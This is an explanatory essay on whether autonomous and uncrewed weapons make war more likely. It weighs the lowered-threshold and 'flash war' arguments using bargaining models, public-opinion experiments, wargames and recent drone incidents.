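# Do autonomous weapons make war more likely? The lowered threshold for force and the risk of "flash war"

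## What are the two arguments, and what exactly do they blame?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners have argued about such weapons at the United Nations for years. Most of that debate concerns conduct in war: whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian, and who is responsible when it cannot. A smaller part concerns whether the weapons would make war more likely, and two arguments recur there.

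The threshold argument holds that leaders hesitate to fight partly because their own soldiers may die. If autonomous weapons keep those soldiers out of danger, leaders hesitate less and use force when less is at stake, which is called lowering the threshold for force. The speed argument is that people may lose control of the fighting because machines can trade fire faster than people can follow. Two forces of machines might then start or widen a war that nobody on either side decided on, usually called a flash war.

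An invented incident illustrates both arguments. Arvia and Belmar each claim a mountain ridge, and Belmar's border guards build a hut on it. Arvia's infantry could retake the ridge but might lose thirty soldiers. The cabinet decides the hut is not worth those deaths and sends a diplomatic note. According to the threshold argument, if Arvia had forty armed drones, its generals could offer to clear the ridge without risking any of their own soldiers, and the cabinet would quickly agree.

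The speed argument is about exchanges like this one. Arvia's commanders have set the drones to attack any weapon that fires on them. Belmar's commanders have set an air-defence battery to shoot at whatever crosses the border. One drone drifts two hundred metres across it. The battery fires at the drone, the other drones destroy the battery and its crew, and Belmar's own autonomous munitions, already circling nearby, hit the trucks that launched the drones, two miles inside Arvia. The exchange takes about three minutes. Neither government meant to attack the other's home territory, and both now have deaths to avenge.

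### Which weapons count

The definition above follows a 2012 Pentagon directive. Physicist Jürgen Altmann and political scientist Frank Sauer, who both belong to a group that campaigns for robot arms control, also use that definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). A remotely piloted weapon, such as the Reaper drone, also has nobody aboard, but a distant human chooses its targets. "Uncrewed weapon" covers both autonomous and remotely piloted weapons.

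Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who also worked at the Pentagon, uses a similar test in his book *Army of None* (2018): a weapon is autonomous if it searches for a target, decides to engage it and engages it by itself. By that test, autonomous weapons are not new. Klare (2018), in a review also titled *Army of None*, picks out two of Scharre's examples. Aegis, the radar and missile system that protects American warships, has a mode that fires at incoming planes and missiles automatically, though the crew can abort. The Israeli Harpy drone circles over an area, searches for enemy radars and dives on them.

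Altmann and Sauer prefer to call the older defensive systems "automatic". These systems sit on a ship, a trailer or a fixed site and repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits. They fire at objects such as missiles and mortar shells, which arrive too fast for a person to react. Altmann and Sauer admit that the line between automatic and autonomous is blurry. A system that fires back at the source of incoming fire, for example, is hard to classify.

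How we define autonomous weapons determines how much history we have to go on. The plain definition includes Aegis, which seems right, and would mean that navies have had autonomous weapons for decades without one starting a war. Excluding Aegis would leave very little history. But a ship shooting down missiles aimed at it is a poor guide to what happens when both sides send out autonomous weapons to search for targets and attack them.

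### What is in use in late 2026

In 2017 Altmann and Sauer wrote that autonomous weapons, in their narrower sense, were not yet operational. That may no longer be true, although the armies in Ukraine use more modest systems at scale. An operator picks a target, and software then locks on and steers the drone through the last stretch of the attack. Because a person chooses the target, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from a Washington research institute, puts the average range of this target-recognition software in combat at about a kilometre, and finds that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed.

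In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* about a one-off test held some two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in what he called "Terminator mode", with no video or radio link, to attack whatever they found. Nobody watched the attacks, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), people later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

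Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that the claim comes from a man in the drone business and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets without a human. The claim is still plausible, because Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that its forces are testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. But the only evidence for the deaths is the account of one witness with a stake in the claim and an inference from aerial video taken afterwards.

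The evidence for the other case is better. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model aeroplane, exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, which found that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. It had a camera but no antenna for communicating with an operator. It carried an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer worth a few hundred dollars, so Ukrainian experts could read the terrain images it steered by and the code showing what its makers had trained it to attack. The experts work for one side in the war, and part of their case rests on wreckage from other Molniyas, but Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own.

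Accounts differ on what the drone selected. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), a machine-written summary, says the drone independently selected the gas station. In Meduza's fuller account, an operator programmes the drone to fly to a particular gas station, where it picks its final target, such as propane tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that human operators programmed it to destroy the tanks. The last two accounts are similar, in that people chose the place and the kind of object and left the choice of the particular tank to the software. In both, people chose the gas station, a choice the OECD summary attributes to the drone.

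The drone did not reach a tank either. It failed to get around a building next to the station and exploded there, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The drone was an autonomous weapon, but it did not select the three people it killed. They died because it steered badly during an attack that humans had ordered on a city gas station.

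Russia may have gone further with another model, the V2U. Ukrainian analysts who took apart captured V2Us found none of the parts an operator would need to control them, and CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that the drones appear to select targets independently and coordinate in groups. The war in Ukraine shows that autonomous weapons exist, but it began with an ordinary invasion, so it can't show whether these weapons make a government at peace more willing to fight.

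### Stability, and the ways of losing it

The vocabulary for that question comes from the Cold War, when American and Soviet planners each feared that the other side might destroy their nuclear forces in a surprise attack. The strategist Thomas Schelling saw that this fear could lead to a war neither side wanted. He gave the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may suspect that the other is about to shoot. Each also knows that the other has the same suspicion, which gives him another reason to shoot first.

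A simple example shows how weapons can affect the decision to attack. Suppose a country loses nothing if there is peace, 100 if it is struck first, and 60 if it strikes first. A leader who puts the probability of an enemy attack at *p* expects to lose 100*p* by waiting and 60 by attacking, so attacking is the better choice once *p* passes 0.6. Now suppose new weapons favour the attacker, so that a country striking first loses only 20. The first-mover advantage, the gain from attacking before the opponent does, grows from 40 to 80, and attacking becomes the better choice once *p* passes 0.2. The leader also knows that the enemy can make the same calculation, which raises *p*, even though neither side has become more aggressive.

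Strategic stability is the condition in which rivals have little incentive of this kind to strike first and war is unlikely to start by mistake. Horowitz (2026) says in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a stable situation can still end in war if at least one side deliberately chooses it. Writers on autonomous weapons use "strategic stability" for several different things.

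*First-strike stability* is the narrowest. It depends on whether the forces themselves give an advantage to whoever attacks first, as in the arithmetic above. Altmann and Sauer recall that multiple-warhead missiles damaged it during the Cold War by increasing the fear of a disarming strike. That fear put pressure on leaders to launch on warning, in the ten to thirty minutes before enemy warheads arrived.

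*Crisis stability* is the broader question of whether the parties to a tense confrontation can keep it from turning into war. It depends as much on having time to decide as on firepower. In 1985 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which Altmann and Sauer quote, called a weapon destabilising if it gave leaders in a crisis strong reasons to attack "quickly before there is much time to collect reliable information".

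*Arms-race stability* concerns the years before any crisis. It fails when each side's deployments provoke further deployments by the other. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, said that the United States would not hand lethal decisions to machines except where events moved too fast for humans to react. He conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider. If the rival reasons the same way, both end up with weapons that neither much wanted.

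The last factor is *control over ending a war*. Leaders who want a ceasefire have to be able to stop their own forces, and Klare quotes Scharre's worry that autonomous weapons have "no ability to step back from the brink of war". A more basic practical problem than the machine's lack of judgment is that an army cannot recall a drone that has no radio link, and Kokhanovskyy's ten quadcopters had none.

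The speed argument belongs under crisis stability, with consequences for the other three. The threshold argument does not fit well under any of the four. Arvia's cabinet wanted the ridge and found a low-risk way to take it. It did not fear an attack or misread anything. A war that began like that would be deliberate, and so, on Horowitz's account, compatible with strategic stability. A region could be stable in the Cold War sense and still have many small, low-risk fights that governments chose to start.

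Wars nobody chose come about in two ways. In accidental escalation, a conflict grows because of an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction. This nearly happened in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack that was not happening. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. In inadvertent escalation, a conflict grows because a deliberate act provokes the other side more than intended. If Belmar had mistaken the drones over the ridge for the start of an invasion and called up its reserves, the escalation would have been inadvertent.

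The firing on the ridge is harder to classify. The drone strayed by accident, but the battery that shot at it was working as its commanders had set it up to, and so were the drones that shot back. People deliberately switched the weapons on, but no one intended the particular attacks that followed. Autonomous weapons make this mixed case more common, and better engineering will not remove it, because none of the machines that opened fire was broken.

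### Robotics or autonomy?

Each half of the ridge story blames something different. In chapter 18 of *Army of None*, Scharre separates the two with a test from the political scientist Michael Horowitz. The test compares an autonomous weapon with a similar uncrewed weapon whose targets a human still chooses. Any difference between them is the effect of autonomy. People tend to compare an autonomous weapon with a soldier or a piloted plane instead, which changes two things at once, because it removes the human from both danger and the choice of target. Differences that appear only in that comparison are effects of robotics, of having nobody aboard, which is already true of armed drones.

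The threshold argument is mainly about robotics. If forty pilots in a trailer flew Arvia's drones, the cabinet would make the same decision, because there would still be no Arvian deaths in the fight for the ridge. The speed argument is mainly about autonomy. If people controlled every shot on both sides, the three-minute exchange probably would not happen, or would happen slowly enough for somebody to pick up a telephone. Horowitz's work on autonomous weapons and deterrence has the same focus. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, which introduces a talk on the subject, names the two features he examines as greater operational speed and less human control over battlefield choices, and does not include the safety of one's own troops.

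The word "mainly" is needed in both sentences. A remotely piloted weapon needs a crew and a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Autonomy removes the need for the link and reduces the need for a crew, so it could let more governments use force cheaply and without losing their own soldiers, and in places where remote piloting would fail. That would lower the threshold for force, though indirectly. Conversely, Cold War leaders with only minutes to decide on a launch were under severe time pressure without any autonomous weapons.

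The test also helps explain why Scharre presses only the flash war argument, though writers often cite him for both. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he asks whether machine interactions could become so fast that they escalate into a flash war. He is cautious about the threshold argument. Anyone who accepts the comparison has reason to be, because the argument would count equally against drones that many armies already fly.

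Altmann and Sauer are less careful on this point. They acknowledge extrapolating partly from experience with remotely controlled weapons. The extrapolation is weak for the speed argument, since a remotely piloted drone can't act faster than its pilot. It is reasonable for the threshold argument, and the surveys and the record of drone strikes are fair evidence. But that evidence is about removing soldiers from danger, and it would be the same if no machine had ever chosen a target.

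## Do weapons that spare soldiers make it easier to start a fight?

The threshold argument usually rests on public opinion. It holds that when fewer soldiers die, fewer voters object, so leaders risk less by ordering attacks and will order more of them. This assumes casualty aversion, the tendency of public support for a military operation to fall as a country's own losses rise.

There is good evidence for casualty aversion, at least in democracies. Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, a study for the US Army War College, point to Vietnam and Somalia, where public opposition after costly battles may have hastened American withdrawals even though American forces were still much stronger. Researchers disagree about how powerful the effect is. Gelpi and colleagues, whom Walsh and Schulzke quote, think the public cares most about whether the mission will succeed. Charles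 Hyde calls casualty aversion a myth, but he also found strong evidence that politicians and senior officers believe in it. That belief is nearly enough to support the threshold argument, because leaders decide whether to use force. A president who wrongly thinks voters will not tolerate deaths will still hesitate to send troops and welcome the option of using drones instead.

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, a 2024 paper for a machine-learning conference, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons will comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than soldiers would. They argue that wars could still become more frequent, and that better engineering would make the problem worse because more capable weapons replace more soldiers. Total deaths could then rise even if each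 war killed fewer people.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues predict different effects depending on how evenly matched the opponents are. When a strong country attacks a weak one, the attacker loses few of its own people, so a war of aggression provokes less opposition at home. The weaker side cannot kill soldiers who are not there, and may turn to terrorism and assassination to inflict losses on the attacker. Between countries of similar strength, the researchers expect more low-intensity conflicts, any of which could grow into a larger war. They support these predictions with other people's research but do not test them. Although the paper's title attributes the danger to autonomy, the harm they describe comes from keeping soldiers off the battlefield, which remotely piloted weapons can also do.

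Their remedy is to require a significant human presence on the battlefield. Scharre criticized this sort of proposal in a 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, saying that no military in history had deliberately put itself at risk, and that making war more horrible in the hope of having less of it might just produce more horrible war. His criticism is a good reason to doubt that governments would adopt the remedy, but it does not show that the diagnosis is wrong.

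### What cheaper fighting does to a bargain

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) raises a more basic difficulty. Both sides lose something by fighting, so whatever the outcome of a war, both would have done better to agree to it without fighting. Anyone who argues that a weapon makes war more likely by reducing those losses therefore also has to explain why the two sides fail to make a deal.

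Suppose Arvia and Belmar are disputing a district worth 1 to each of them, and the winner of a war would take all of it. Arvia would win with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side the equivalent of 0.2 of the district. Arvia can therefore expect 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 from fighting, and Belmar can expect 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Arvia would rather accept any share above 0.4 than fight, and Belmar would rather let Arvia have any share below 0.8. Any split that gives Arvia between 0.4 and 0.8 is therefore better for both of them than war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. In general, it runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs of war.

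If Arvia gets drones that cut its cost to 0.05, it can expect 0.55 from a war, and the range shrinks to between 0.55 and 0.8. If Arvia holds half the district, it was content with that share before but would now rather fight than keep it. Belmar would also rather give up a little more land than fight, so there is still plenty of room for a deal. So far, the drones have raised Arvia's demands without causing a war.

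In this model, losses matter relative to the value of the prize. Thirty dead soldiers would be a huge loss for a hut on a ridge but a small one for a province, so lower losses let a government credibly threaten war over smaller things. Arvia's cabinet would not fight for the hut with infantry, so any threat to do so was empty. With drones, the threat is credible. If Belmar understands this, it might take the hut down before anyone fires.

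Reducing the losses from war makes it more likely only if there is also another problem, usually thought to be private information. Each government knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not. They cannot simply tell each other, because each has a reason to sound tougher than it is.

Suppose Arvia thinks Belmar is equally likely to be reluctant (a war would cost it 0.3) or determined (a war would cost it only 0.1). A reluctant Belmar would let Arvia have up to 0.9 of the district, and a determined one would give up only 0.7. Arvia can demand 0.7 and be sure of getting it, or demand 0.9 and face an even chance of war. Without drones, a war is worth 0.4 to Arvia, so demanding 0.9 is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. This is less than the certain 0.7, so Arvia makes the smaller demand. With drones, a war is worth 0.55 to Arvia and demanding 0.9 is worth 0.725,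 so Arvia demands 0.9 and the probability of war rises from zero to one half.

These numbers were chosen to show the effect. If Arvia thought there was only a one-in-five chance that Belmar was reluctant, it would play safe with or without drones. Fearon also accepts that when a prize can't be divided, small costs can make war rational even if neither side is hiding anything. He thinks such prizes are rare because governments can usually pay each other or add other issues to the deal.

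### What if both sides have robots?

In the model, the problem gets worse when both countries have the weapons, because each side's lower cost narrows the range from that side's end. With both costs at 0.05, the range is only 0.55 to 0.65.

That leaves little room for disagreement about who would win. Suppose Arvia and Belmar each believe they have a 0.6 chance of winning. At the old cost of 0.2, each would settle for 0.4 of the district, so they can easily find a split despite their overconfidence. At a cost of 0.05, each insists on at least 0.55, and no split will satisfy both.

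Autonomy itself might make war more likely if military strength moves into software, because rivals may then disagree more often about who is ahead. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a government can count an enemy's planes and tanks, but has no good way to find out whose swarming algorithm is better except by fighting. He also thinks AI could help by making it harder to gather forces for a surprise attack without being seen, and he does not claim to know which effect is larger.

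Wars may also be harder to end when both sides fight with machines. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, argues that a battle between machines shows whose machines are better but, unless the machines are very expensive, shows little about which side is willing to suffer more. He expects conflicts to become more frequent and less decisive. He also expects more attacks on civilians, because a government that wants to hurt its enemy will look for targets whose loss hurts more than the loss of machines.

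Scharre doubts that robots will make war bloodless. The inventor of the Gatling gun, an ancestor of the machine gun, hoped that faster firing would mean fewer soldiers on the battlefield, but machine guns helped to kill enormous numbers of them in the First World War. Scharre expects people to stay near the front, partly because short-range radio links are easier to protect, and thinks that people will have to suffer and die before wars end. He may well be right, but according to the threshold argument, a leader who expects a bloodless war would still be more willing to start one.

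RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation finished in 2023, uses a game-theoretic model in which major powers confront each other over a third country. In this model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the attacker's chances, lowering the economic cost of fighting or raising the political benefits. None of these effects is certain, and each would only slightly increase the incentive for America's competitors to use force.

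Raising a side's chance of winning, unlike lowering its costs, does not shrink the range of settlements both sides would accept. If Arvia's probability of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and each side's cost stays at 0.2, the range moves to between 0.5 and 0.9. Arvia can demand more, but the range is as wide as before. The dissertation even recommends using the technology to help keep the peace. The United States would improve its prospects of victory and make mobilisation cheaper, so that its commitment to defend the third country becomes more believable.

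The dissertation also looked at public opinion in Russia, where robotic technology had no significant effect on support for a proposed military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence. This finding counts against the idea that casualties influence voters everywhere. It counts less against the argument about democracies, and Russians have reasons to be careful about what they tell pollsters.

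### Asking the public

Most of the direct evidence comes from the United States. In early 2015 Walsh and Schulzke recruited more than 3,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read one of twelve mock news stories, assigned at random, about a planned American attack in Yemen. The stories differed in the means of attack (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and its purpose (to strike terrorists, punish a state that threatened oil shipments, stop mass killings or protect a government from its internal enemies). About 300 people read each story.

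Readers then rated the attack on a four-point scale. Drones were more popular than ground troops for all four purposes, and more popular than piloted aircraft for every purpose except stopping mass killings. But the differences were small. Average support was just below "somewhat approve" for drones and lower, towards "somewhat disapprove", for the alternatives. The gap in support between drones and troops was about the same size as the gap between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip an evenly divided public in favour of an attack but would not make an unpopular war popular.

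This result is modest, even though the test favored a larger one. The drone stories stated outright that no American military personnel would be at risk, which a real president might struggle to promise.

Walsh and Schulzke's later book, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), used the polling company YouGov for further experiments and described the effects of drones as "important but nuanced". Drones can reduce the harm of war both by keeping the pilot safe and by watching a target for hours so that they can strike when fewer bystanders are around. Support for drone strikes might therefore increase partly out of concern for foreign civilians, as well as for American soldiers. *Prone to Drone*, a dissertation that varied the amount and type of risk in a series of experiments, found that people saw drones as less risky than ground forces and supported military action more as a result.

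Walsh's later work with Jared McDonald helped undermine his own finding. They noticed that people who read about a drone strike may guess why the government chose drones, for example because the area is too dangerous for troops. Readers of the drone story and readers of the troop story would then be picturing different wars, so the experiment would be comparing more than weapons. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020), they ran three new experiments in which the weather determined whether the attack used drones or troops. Support no longer differed between the two.

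The best-controlled comparison finds that drones have no effect on public support for using force, and the earlier one finds a small effect. These results count against the expectation of some drone critics that voters would accept any war in which none of their own soldiers died.

These experiments don't disprove the threshold argument, though, because they compare an attack with drones to the same attack with something else. Arvia's cabinet had already decided against sending infantry, so it was choosing between drones and a diplomatic note. If a government would never send troops to a dangerous place but would send drones, then drones have lowered the threshold there, even if voters would have liked both operations equally well. Measuring that effect would require studying the leaders who make the choice.

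### Does it matter who picks the target?

The Americans Walsh and Schulzke studied were judging remotely piloted drones. In 2015 the two predicted that autonomous drones would not change the casualty calculation, since remote pilots are already safe thousands of miles away. That seems right, so if autonomy changes public support, it must do so in some other way.

In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) directly varied autonomy in three experiments on a representative sample of Americans. Handing control from a human to a machine made little difference to how reliable people thought the system was, but it reduced their interpersonal trust and the blame they placed on the military operator when a mistake killed civilians. A government might find the reduction in blame convenient, but it doesn't show that people would also forgive the president who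 ordered the attack, or that they would support a new war.

Surveys in other countries suggest that autonomy is a political liability. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Support fell as the uses became more lethal and as machines took over more of the decision. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall.

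Both surveys were about weapons, not about whether to go to war, so they are indirect evidence. Still, a leader would be unlikely to win support by announcing that machines would choose the targets. If autonomous weapons do make force more tempting, it is probably because they spare soldiers or work better, despite what voters think of them.

### Other reasons to reach for a drone

Some evidence about decision-makers comes from a two-day wargame held in October 2015 by the Center for a New American Security, the Washington research institute where Scharre now works. The participants were experts from the military, universities, the media and international organisations. *Game of Drones*, the institute's report, describes how four teams, representing two major powers, a minor power and a non-state group, played twelve scenarios. The teams could choose freely between drones and ordinary weapons.

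Every team used drones in every scenario, though rarely drones alone. The organisers concluded that drones lowered the threshold for military action in some circumstances. Teams flew them over enemy territory where they might not have risked a pilot. One major power used them to support friendly forces in a murky conflict that had little political will behind it at home. Teams tended to go back to conventional forces when they needed to act decisively.

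Nobody in the exercise played the same scenarios without drones, so the claim that teams would otherwise have held back rests on the judgement of people who were there. The players also had no voters to answer to. It is hard to say which feature of the drones tempted the teams, because the drones were cheap, they put no pilot at risk, and a team could deny owning them or claim to have lost control of them.

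The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci makes a similar point about real governments in *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*. He points out that drones could make war easier for reasons other than saving soldiers. He cites a 2013 speech in which President Obama defended drone strikes by warning that conventional operations could make Americans look like an occupying army and set off an international crisis. Foreign governments may find a drone strike easier to accept than troops, and journalists find it harder to cover. Di Nucci even allows that drones could make war easier and still lead to more deaths on the attacker's side, if its enemies respond with terrorism against its civilians. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear the same response from weaker opponents.

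If Di Nucci is right, the public-opinion surveys have been testing the wrong causal link, because drones could considerably lower the threshold for using force without changing how anyone votes.

### Would a lower threshold be so bad?

Di Nucci's paper also discusses an objection from Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu, who think a lower threshold might be welcome because governments sometimes refuse to fight when they ought to. They cite the Clinton administration, which stayed out of Rwanda partly for fear of losing soldiers, and argue that casualty aversion also made the intervention in Kosovo less effective. If drones remove that fear, governments could intervene more often and more effectively to protect civilians.

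Beauchamp and Savulescu have a fair point, because the threshold argument does not show that all the extra uses of force would be unjust. But these weapons are available to any government that can afford them, including those with no interest in rescuing anyone. Di Nucci rightly asks whether the additional rescues would make up for the additional wars, a question their argument does not settle.

It is also unclear how much drones would help with the rescues. Walsh and Schulzke's respondents preferred drones to ground troops for stopping mass killings, as Beauchamp and Savulescu would hope, but they liked piloted aircraft even better. In Rwanda, many of the killers used machetes and lived in the same villages as their victims. Armed drones might have broken up some roadblocks, but protecting people from their neighbours would have taken soldiers on the ground, who would have been in danger.

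## Does losing machines instead of people calm a crisis or weaken deterrence?

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg accepts that leaders will use force more often if they have drones. But he thinks the resulting clashes will stay small, because a government that has lost a machine has less reason to hit back than one that has lost people. If he is right, a lower threshold for force could lead to more skirmishes but not more wars.

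Two incidents from 2015 illustrate his point. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing any aircraft and did not visibly retaliate. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and a pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, and imposed sanctions.

### Seven teams and one missing aircraft

To test the idea, Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams, each playing an American military planning cell. In the scenario, an invented country called Katunia had just shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory, and each team had thirty minutes to recommend a response. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was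 an MC-12, a small piloted plane whose crew of four had died. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

None of the four teams that had lost a drone recommended a military strike, but all three teams that had lost a crew did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. One officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The teams that had lost a crew still tried to limit the damage, and one chose to hit only one missile launcher. But two of them also sent troops into Katunia to bring back the bodies.

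Seven teams is a small sample, but the result was as lopsided as it could be. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the same three teams would have ordered strikes whichever version they read. There are 35 ways to choose three teams out of seven, so the chance that exactly those three would get the piloted version is 1 in 35, or about 3%.

The games can't show whether the teams were reacting to the presence of a crew or to four deaths. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American officers about a similar shootdown, and varied whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. On average, officers wanted a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a piloted plane, even when the pilot survived. In an earlier survey of 78 officers, reported in his dissertation *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), 17 of 21 wanted a show of force or an airstrike when the pilot died,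 compared with 10 of 19 when American forces rescued the pilot and 7 of 19 when the aircraft was a drone. The pilot's death seems to have mattered more than the pilot's presence.

The players were military planners, and the civilians who would make the real decision might choose differently. Nobody played Katunia, so the games stopped at the first response. The games also involved an unarmed drone, and restraint over losing a machine does not extend to losing people to one. In the ridge story, Arvia might accept the loss of its drone, but its other drones killed the crew of Belmar's battery, and Belmar would react to those deaths as it would to any others.

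### More clashes, smaller clashes

The dissertation also has a result that points the other way. Lin-Greenberg asked officers how far they would go against an armed aircraft that was approaching a coalition base and ignoring radio calls. 20 of 39 would shoot it down if it was a drone, but only 4 of 39 would if it was a piloted plane. Officers shoot more readily at drones for much the same reason that they forgive the loss of one, which is that nobody is aboard.

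Combining the two surveys gives a rough estimate of the net effect. About 51% of officers would shoot down the drone, and about 37% would want a military response to losing one. If we treat these shares as probabilities, the chance that an intrusion leads to both is about 19%. For a piloted plane whose pilot dies, the figures are 10% and 81%, which gives about 8%. By this estimate, a drone flight is more than twice as likely to end in a shootdown and a military response, even before we allow for governments sending more drones than piloted planes. The exact numbers are unreliable because the surveys described different incidents and the groups were tiny. Still, if there are many more shootdowns, restraint after each one may not mean less fighting overall.

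Lin-Greenberg's later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), argues that drone operations are less likely to grow into larger conflicts than similar operations with crewed aircraft. Alnajar, who reviewed it, complains that the book treats drone operations as more frequent and less escalatory but never assesses how the two together affect the total amount of violence. This seems to me the right objection to the book's policy advice, which includes reconsidering limits on drone exports.

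The book also concedes, as Alnajar points out, that drones shrink the bargaining range.

### Real shootdowns

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. President Trump approved airstrikes in response, then called them off, saying the likely deaths were not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States launched a cyberattack instead. Trump said a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". The case fits Lin-Greenberg's argument well, although the United States still came close to bombing Iran over the loss of a drone.

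Japan's response to Chinese drones fits the other half of the pattern, the greater readiness to shoot drones down. After a Chinese drone flew near the disputed Senkaku islands in September 2013, Japan's government drew up rules letting its forces shoot down foreign drones that entered its airspace and ignored warnings. These rules were more aggressive than those for piloted planes. China replied that it would treat such a shootdown as an act of war, a threat that has not been tested.

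NATO jets have shot down drones over Poland, Latvia and Lithuania, and none of these shootdowns led to fighting between Russia and NATO. In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones flew into Poland, and NATO jets shot down some of them. Later that month, according to Estonia, three Russian fighters spent twelve minutes in its airspace, and NATO jets intercepted them without firing. In June 2026 a French jet shot down a drone over Latvia. The Jerusalem Post's *French fighter jet shoots down Russian drone in NATO airspace* calls the drone Russian, but the Latvian army did not say who had launched it, only that Russian electronic warfare had sent it across the border. In September 2026 NATO jets shot down a drone over Lithuania that had probably come from Belarus and was likely carrying explosives, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *NATO jets down drone in Lithuanian airspace* (2026).

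Such cases show that a government can publicly lose a drone and not retaliate, but not how often this happens or whether the absence of a crew was the reason. Russia was already fighting a war in Ukraine and had little to gain from a second one with NATO. Governments also sometimes choose not to strike back after losing a crew. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States mobilised a large force but did not attack.

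A drone can also set off events that put people at risk. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had crossed from Syria, and sent jets to bomb the site that controlled it. Syria shot down one of the jets. Israel then reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences, even though, as Alnajar notes, the pilot survived. One could count this as a drone incident that escalated or as proof that piloted jets cause the escalation, and we can't tell which is right from a list of selected cases.

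### Why put soldiers at risk?

If nobody minds losing a drone much, an enemy has less to fear from destroying one. This is a problem for deterrence, which depends on threats that the other side believes. A government with no intention of fighting can still make a threat. A costly signal is an act that shows resolve because a bluffing government would be unwilling to do it.

*Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) describes two ways a government can make a threat credible. It can sink costs, such as by mobilising an army, which is expensive whether or not there is a war. Or it can tie its hands, such as by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. A tripwire force, a small body of troops stationed where an invader would have to attack them, does some of both. Britain leads a NATO force in Estonia that is much smaller than the Russian army. But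 a Russian invasion would probably kill British soldiers, and a British prime minister would then find it very hard to stay out of the war.

The responses of the officers in Lin-Greenberg's wargame suggest that a row of drones in the same place would not have that effect. In a separate exercise about how to watch the border, one team considered sending a piloted plane partly because it thought Katunia would be more reluctant to shoot at it than at a drone. A 2020 RAND wargame also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones.

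Sterbenz and Trager think the answer depends on how much damage the opponent can do. Cheap weapons help a strong state coerce a weak one, as with the hut on the ridge. Suppose the ridge is worth 5 to Arvia, which has an 80% chance of winning it, so its expected gain from fighting is 4 before losses. If drones cut its losses in a battle from 10 to 1, Arvia would gain by fighting, so it would hardly need an expensive gesture to make its threat believable.

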